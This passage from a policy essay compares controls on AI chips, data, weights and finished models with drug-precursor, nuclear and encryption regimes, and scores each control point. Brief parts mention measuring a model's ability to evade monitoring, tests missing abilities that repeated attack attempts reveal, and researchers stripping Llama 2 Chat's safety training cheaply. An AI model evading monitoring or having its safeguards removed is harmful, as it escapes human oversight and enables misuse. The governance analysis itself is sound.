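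In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit would miss. Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models that were released at different times but whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading closed models, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit. Ivanov treats this as the most a limit could slow progress, because companies that couldn't improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else.

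Halving the speed of progress would still matter a lot, which is roughly why Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its flaws. They want a neutral third party to run it, which Pachocki doesn't specify. They worry more about what happens when a limit ends. Researchers would keep discovering better algorithms that their companies weren't allowed to use, and a company that broke the agreement, or a spy who stole the discoveries, could then advance very quickly. They note that other ways of slowing down have a similar problem. If companies keep buying chips but use fewer for research, they can later switch them all back to research.

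Kaplan would keep loss as one measure alongside the finished model's ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Together these measures are harder to game, and they cover reinforcement learning. But someone has to test the finished model and decide what the results mean, which is the practical problem that perplexity was meant to avoid.

### What tests miss, and how long a restriction lasts

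A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test doesn't show that the model lacks it. The testers may have used the wrong instructions, given it too few tools or stopped too soon. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking problem on 2% of its attempts. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the model can't solve it. An attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success, and can usually tell when a hacking attempt has worked.

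A user who pays for more computing on each answer can also bring out abilities that a cheaper test missed. Testers can allow for this by spending a lot on each test, but a later user may have more money or a newer, better tool. Developers therefore need to keep testing after release as tools improve, which helps only if they can still withdraw the model.

Testing a finished model also comes late. By then the weights exist, so a thief can take them, and the company may already be using the model for its own research. Evaluators could test unfinished versions during training, and a forecast of the model's loss gives some warning before training starts. Only a power to block training would keep a dangerous model from existing. Officials would have to use that power based on a forecast, so they would sometimes block harmless models, at great cost to the company.

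Governments may also be slow to use any power they have. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A waiting period partly avoids this problem because it starts automatically, without a decision from officials.

Even a well-enforced restriction on one model works only briefly, because cheaper or open-weight models soon match the restricted one. In October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, so a developer who releases a new model only to trusted organisations gives them roughly half a year to find and repair flaws in their software. That delay is useful because a software company can fix a flaw in days and send the repair to millions of computers. The delay is much less useful against a model that could help someone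 make a pathogen, since a new vaccine takes longer than half a year to develop, test and distribute.

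## Which lessons from chemicals carry over, and which control point suits which aim?

The chemical regimes are a good guide to controlling AI chips, a fair one for specialised data and a poor one for model weights. Like chemicals, chips are goods that someone has to make, ship and sell, so officials can license sales and track shipments. Weights are files, which anyone who has them can copy. Because of these differences, chip controls suit some aims very well and others hardly at all.

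### Chips and pill presses

Like some precursors, advanced chips come from few suppliers, and their shipments leave records. The records are probably more complete for chips. The UN's notice system captures only the trade that exporters report. In the year to November 2024, exporters reported two grams of the fentanyl precursor ANPP, but governments had seized more than 580 kg of it in 2023, according to INCB, which suspects that unregistered sellers supplied it. An unregistered workshop can't make an H100, so nearly every smuggled Nvidia chip was first sold by a known company that recorded the sale.

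Lawful medicines show that tracking can work well when officials know who the makers are. UN News (2026) reports that diversion of lawfully produced narcotic drugs is "very low". Traffickers can make their own drugs instead, an option that chip smugglers don't have.

But AI chips, unlike drug precursors, aren't used up. A laboratory that makes methamphetamine every week has to keep buying ingredients, which gives officials repeated chances to catch it. A smuggled chip can train one model after another for years. If smuggling into China stopped tomorrow, most of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates had arrived by the end of 2025 would probably keep running.

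How much this matters depends on what the chips' owner wants to do with them. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, chips that are just enough for a frontier training run today will supply only a twenty-fifth of the compute such a run needs in two years. A rival that wants to stay at the frontier must therefore keep buying chips, just as a drug maker must keep buying precursors, but a group that only wants to run one dangerous model can keep using the chips it has.

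In this respect chips are closer to tablet presses and reaction vessels, which the 1988 drug convention covers separately. *Article 13 Materials and Equipment* is a single sentence that obliges governments to take "such measures as they deem appropriate" to keep equipment and materials from illicit drug makers, and to cooperate. Unlike Article 12, it has no list, record-keeping rules or system of advance notice. An early draft of the convention would have required exporters to report each foreign sale of a tableting machine in advance, so that one government could alert the other.

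INCB has tried to fill the gap with voluntary tools. In 2020 it published guidelines that offer governments a choice of measures, and it keeps a monitoring list of equipment. In 2022 it combined its work on chemicals and equipment in one strategy. It is also working with the World Customs Organization on separate customs codes for selected machines.

The results of equipment controls are hard to judge. In the year to November 2024, governments reported 130 equipment incidents to INCB, 115 of them involving tableting machines. The United States reported 109 of the 130, all border seizures, so the figures may mostly show which country looks for these machines. INCB's *Technical report on illicit drug manufacturing equipment* (2025) says that most of the seized tablet presses were new commercial machines, which smugglers often ship in pieces and reassemble. Laboratories also buy second-hand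 equipment locally and modify it, which makes the original seller hard to find. Giommoni and colleagues' review covered only precursor controls, so it doesn't show whether controlling equipment reduces the supply of drugs.

Most of this equipment also has ordinary industrial uses, as INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted* points out, and this makes prosecution harder. INCB surveyed 30 national associations of judges. In about half of their countries, prosecutors had no specific law on drug-making equipment and had to prove that a supplier intended or knew about the illegal use. American export rules avoid much of this problem because sending a controlled chip to China without a licence is illegal whatever the buyer plans to do with it. The November 2026 limit on renting chips abroad brings the problem back because it depends on what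 the seller knows.

In March 2026 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs tried to strengthen Article 13. According to Mexico News Daily's *UN approves a Mexico-led initiative to curb synthetic drug production*, its resolution urges governments to pass laws against the diversion of tableting and encapsulating machines while protecting lawful trade. CND Blog's *Plenary* records 45 votes in favour, three abstentions and one vote against, by India. India argued that the measures could make medicines more expensive, and that INCB had neither the mandate nor the capacity to monitor trade in equipment.

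China abstained, then cast the only vote against a related American resolution on supply chains, saying the text could harm lawful industry and expose trade secrets. *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), by IDPC, a network of drug-policy groups, notes that access to medicines became politically contentious at the session and that every resolution went to a vote for the second year running.

Article 13 is therefore better evidence against vague duties than against controlling equipment. Chip controls already define what they cover in numbers and require a licence. But they share Article 13's political weakness, because countries that sell the equipment have an interest in looser rules. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, much as India did on behalf of medicine makers.

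### Where the comparison breaks down

The ease of copying a model undermines the most encouraging lesson from chemicals, that a control can help even if it stops only part of the supply. Successful precursor controls made drugs scarcer, which raised prices or lowered purity. A model doesn't become scarcer or weaker when police seize one copy. Someone who steals its weights can give the same model to a thousand people, so stopping 90% of the copies may achieve almost nothing. The lesson still applies while the weights stay on a developer's servers, because every answer uses the developer's chips and the developer can limit how many answers each customer gets.

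Unlike a batch of methamphetamine, a model can help produce the inputs for its successor, by writing training data or testing new algorithms. This weakens the lesson about how long controls last, because the months or years that drug makers needed to adapt reflect the speed of human chemists. Suppose AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, so that the compute needed for a given capability halved every four months instead of eight. Regulators would then have to lower a training-compute threshold by seven-eighths in a year, instead of about two-thirds, to keep covering models with that capability.

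The same feedback strengthens the case for denying chips to a rival. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a country with a seventh of the computing power can run only about a seventh as many, if its software is equally efficient.

Lawful use is a smaller difference between chemicals and AI, since most chemicals on the original drug tables also have many lawful uses. But officials could ban designer precursors without hurting lawful users, and AI has almost no equivalent. Even the most dangerous virus data can help vaccine researchers, so the advice to start with things that nobody needs lawfully gives AI regulators few targets. Estimates of lawful need don't transfer well either, because there is no agreed way to work out how many AI chips a country like Malaysia needs.

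AI has more in common with the everyday chemicals used in drug making, such as hydrogen gas. INCB considers tight monitoring infeasible for most of these and relies on sellers to notice suspicious orders. German authorities estimate that thieves stole 145,000 litres of hydrogen between 2015 and 2023, enough to help make up to 217 tons of MDMA. Controls on something so common can't stop a determined buyer who needs only a little. Likewise, controls on computing power can't stop a determined buyer who needs only enough to run one model.

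The drug convention also relies on importing governments to act against traffickers, but American chip controls target the importing government itself. So the lesson about advance notice applies only to transit countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

Unlike the cocaine makers who were hurt for years by a control on an oxidiser, states can also spend billions of dollars on a new industry to replace controlled goods. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips provide about a third of Chinese companies' computing power. The Chemical Weapons Convention does restrain states, but only those that have agreed to inspections.

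Despite all these differences, the drawbacks of listing items one at a time carry over from chemicals to AI. INCB warned in its 2021 report that listing substances individually is often reactive and risks producing long lists of chemicals that industry hardly uses. The American order that named Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had the same weakness, because it didn't cover the next equally capable model. Defining chips by total processing performance and density is more like listing a chemical family, since it also covers designs that don't exist yet.

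### A check against other technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, encryption, the internet and genetic engineering rather than chemicals, and reaches broadly similar conclusions about physical and copyable things.

President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever had them, although dozens could have. Governments tried to protect weapons designs, but they couldn't take back a leaked secret, and determined scientists could rediscover it. Non-proliferation efforts therefore concentrated on physical things such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, though they note that enriched uranium has a much narrower range of uses.

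US export controls on encryption illustrate the risks of trying to control software. For about two decades, the US government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of strong encryption. Determined foreign users got it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost significant business. Engineers also built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards, and researchers linked security flaws discovered as late as 2023 to this practice. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of relying on controls over the distribution of software or model weights.

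That warning is too strong for weights a developer has kept secret. A good mathematician could reinvent an encryption method with pencil and paper, but reproducing a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing. The comparison with encryption fits well once the weights have been published.

Genetic engineering is a more relevant precedent for slowing frontier AI. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them after agreeing on restrictions at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. The field was small and the discussion focused on technical safety. A 2023 call for a pause in AI development failed, and many of its signatories ignored it. Several heads of leading AI companies now support limits of some kind, but they disagree about what to measure.

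The internet is the least helpful of the four cases, because its early developers foresaw few dangers to human safety. Vermeer chose all four because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, so they aren't a representative sample of how governments have handled new technology.

### How the control points score

The table applies the eight-question test to each control point. "Good" means that the answer favours control.

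| Question | General data | Specialised data | Chips | Finished models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors detect it and its use? | Poor: copies are everywhere | Fair: laboratories and funders know about new experiments | Good for large clusters, fair for what they compute | Fair on a developer's servers, poor once copied |
| Can its holder or the state exclude people? | Poor: most of it is public | Good until someone publishes it | Good: the holder can unplug a chip or refuse a customer | Good on a developer's servers, poor after release |
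| Can inspectors measure it? | Poor: volume says little about risk | Fair: they can grade it by what it reveals | Good: they can count chips and look up their speed | Poor: tests can miss abilities |
| Are there few suppliers? | Poor: anyone can collect web text | Fair: few laboratories do the riskiest work | Good: TSMC makes most advanced chips | Fair: few companies, but some are in rival states |
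| Is it necessary? | Fair: in bulk, but no single source is | Fair: probably, for some abilities | Good for frontier training, poor for running one copy | Fair: misuse takes a capable model, but not a particular one |
| Is it hard to replace? | Poor: other text or synthetic data will do | Fair: experiments are slow, but models may learn to predict the results | Fair: China makes weaker chips, in smaller numbers | Poor: open-weight models catch up within months |
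| Can a rule spare lawful users? | Poor: nearly everyone's use is lawful | Fair: use is lawful, but few people need the riskiest data | Fair: use is lawful, but AI chips are a tiny share of all chips | Poor: a shutdown affects every customer |
| Do users adapt slowly? | Poor: they can quickly switch sources | Good if they need a new laboratory | Fair: factories take years, but smuggling takes months | Poor: banned users soon open new accounts |

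These ratings are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading. Chips do best overall, but they rate "poor" for running one copy of a model, which is enough to rule them out as the main defence against small groups. Specialised data rates only "fair" on most questions, but it may be the best available control for a few biological dangers.

### Matching controls to aims

To hold back a rival state, a government should start with chips and the equipment and memory needed to make them. China can design its own processors, but it has more trouble replacing ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory. The controls also have to cover rented chips, and developers have to protect their weights from theft. A government can reasonably expect only to delay the rival and limit how widely it can use AI.

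Chip controls offer much less protection against small groups. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Measures taken before publication are more useful, though they mainly delay misuse. They include restricting the most hazardous new biological data, leaving it out of training, and keeping the most dangerous models on the developer's servers.

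Some of the best defences against small groups therefore lie outside AI. Someone who gets bomb instructions from a model still needs the ingredients, and the EU already restricts sales of concentrated hydrogen peroxide and nitric acid. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These checks work whether the instructions came from a closed model, an open model or a book.

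A training-compute threshold is a good first filter for choosing which developers to oversee, because it takes little effort to apply and doesn't have to block anyone. The rules should also cover large companies that stay below the threshold, and officials need a power like the European Commission's to add a small company with an unusually capable model.

Slowing frontier AI development depends on how the leading companies use the chips they already own. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that can communicate freely only within an approved group, which would make large training runs much harder. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky run, but they regard this as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases. For now, the more practical tools are evaluators who work inside the companies and records of how those companies allocate their computing power.

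This aim is also tied to the rivalry with China. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. That is close to the 93-day gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and the best public closed ones. American companies' unreleased models give them a larger lead than that, but companies that repeatedly waited while others did not could still lose much of it. Tighter chip controls could make a slowdown safer for them. An agreement with China would do so more reliably if each side could check the other's compliance.

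### The case for each approach

Supporters of controlling compute argue that rules on how people use AI can't prevent the worst harms. Officials can't find every copy of a model, and Sastry and colleagues add that a model can do great damage without wide use. For example, a model used only inside its developer's laboratory could design a pathogen that later spreads widely. These supporters conclude that regulators need to act during a model's development, and that chips are the easiest input to watch.

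They acknowledge that monitoring computing can expose private information and trade secrets, and that anyone who can veto training runs gains enormous power. They would limit controls to the specialised chips used in AI data centres, which made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and review the rules every year. They also accept that dangerous AI will increasingly run on hardware that nobody can govern, so they propose using the more powerful, governable chips to develop defences first.

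Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur argue for controlling data. Their case is strongest for narrow dangers that compute rules miss, such as a small model trained on data about dangerous viruses. Supporters of compute controls partly accept this. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, so the amount of compute that triggered a report depended on the type of data.

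In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model. Developers change their models almost weekly, so a rule tied to one model soon goes out of date. Rules for a company can cover its security and research practices and all of its models, including those it never releases. Ball later developed the argument with Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025).

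Ball proposes that the government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers who volunteer, rather than rely on a single government regulator. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. This could adapt faster than legislation, but it gives regulators little power over a developer that doesn't volunteer or is based abroad. Focusing on large companies also does little about a small group that has already downloaded a model.

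Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put more weight on harmful uses and on society's ability to withstand them. A model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A persuasive email could be for marketing or fraud, and the recipient's email filter is better placed to distinguish them. They also argue that restricting who can have AI is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile by concentrating the technology in a few companies. Ball agrees that governments should police harmful uses, but thinks such rules can become burdensome and that only developers can do some of the necessary work, such as making models harder to manipulate.

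More recent critics, including Ansari, doubt that controls can rely so heavily on any chokepoint in training when models gain so much ability afterwards. Ansari's survey of the field includes Alexander, who thinks efficient open-weight models have made control through compute partly obsolete, and Gomes, who warns that restricting open-weight models without governing hardware merely moves the risk elsewhere.

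Ansari would keep training-compute thresholds as a first filter and add checks on use, though those checks do little against a state that runs the model itself. The criticism applies much more strongly to thresholds than to export controls, because anyone who wants to run millions of AI agents still needs a large number of chips.

Using several layers of control is a reasonable compromise, but the layers have to fail for different reasons. Suppose two controls each stop 80% of attempts at misuse. If their failures are independent, only 4% of attempts get past both. If they fail on the same attempts, 20% do. Account checks and filters on a developer's servers both become useless when someone publishes the model's weights. DNA order screening still works, so it adds more protection than a third check on the same servers would. Each layer also costs money and inconveniences lawful users, which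 is a good reason to reserve the full set for the most serious dangers.

Many of the disagreements between these camps are about facts. Supporters of compute controls expect dangerous abilities to appear first in expensive models and to remain limited to them long enough for governments to prepare. Their critics expect cheap models to catch up sooner. The case for data controls depends on whether a very capable model can work out what its developer left out of its training data. Researchers could test this by filtering the training data of a much larger model than they have so far. The case for resilience depends on how quickly defenders can act, which differs between software flaws and pathogens.

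Other disagreements are about aims, and better evidence won't settle them. Someone who mainly fears a rival state can tolerate some smuggling, while someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic can't tolerate even one published model that makes it possible. Narayanan and Kapoor treat concentrated control over AI as a danger in itself, while Sastry and colleagues treat it as a risk that safeguards might reduce. Ball considers absolute control unachievable and hopes for "a modicum of order". Even people who agreed on every estimate of chips and algorithms could still disagree about how much power a government should have over who may train a model.
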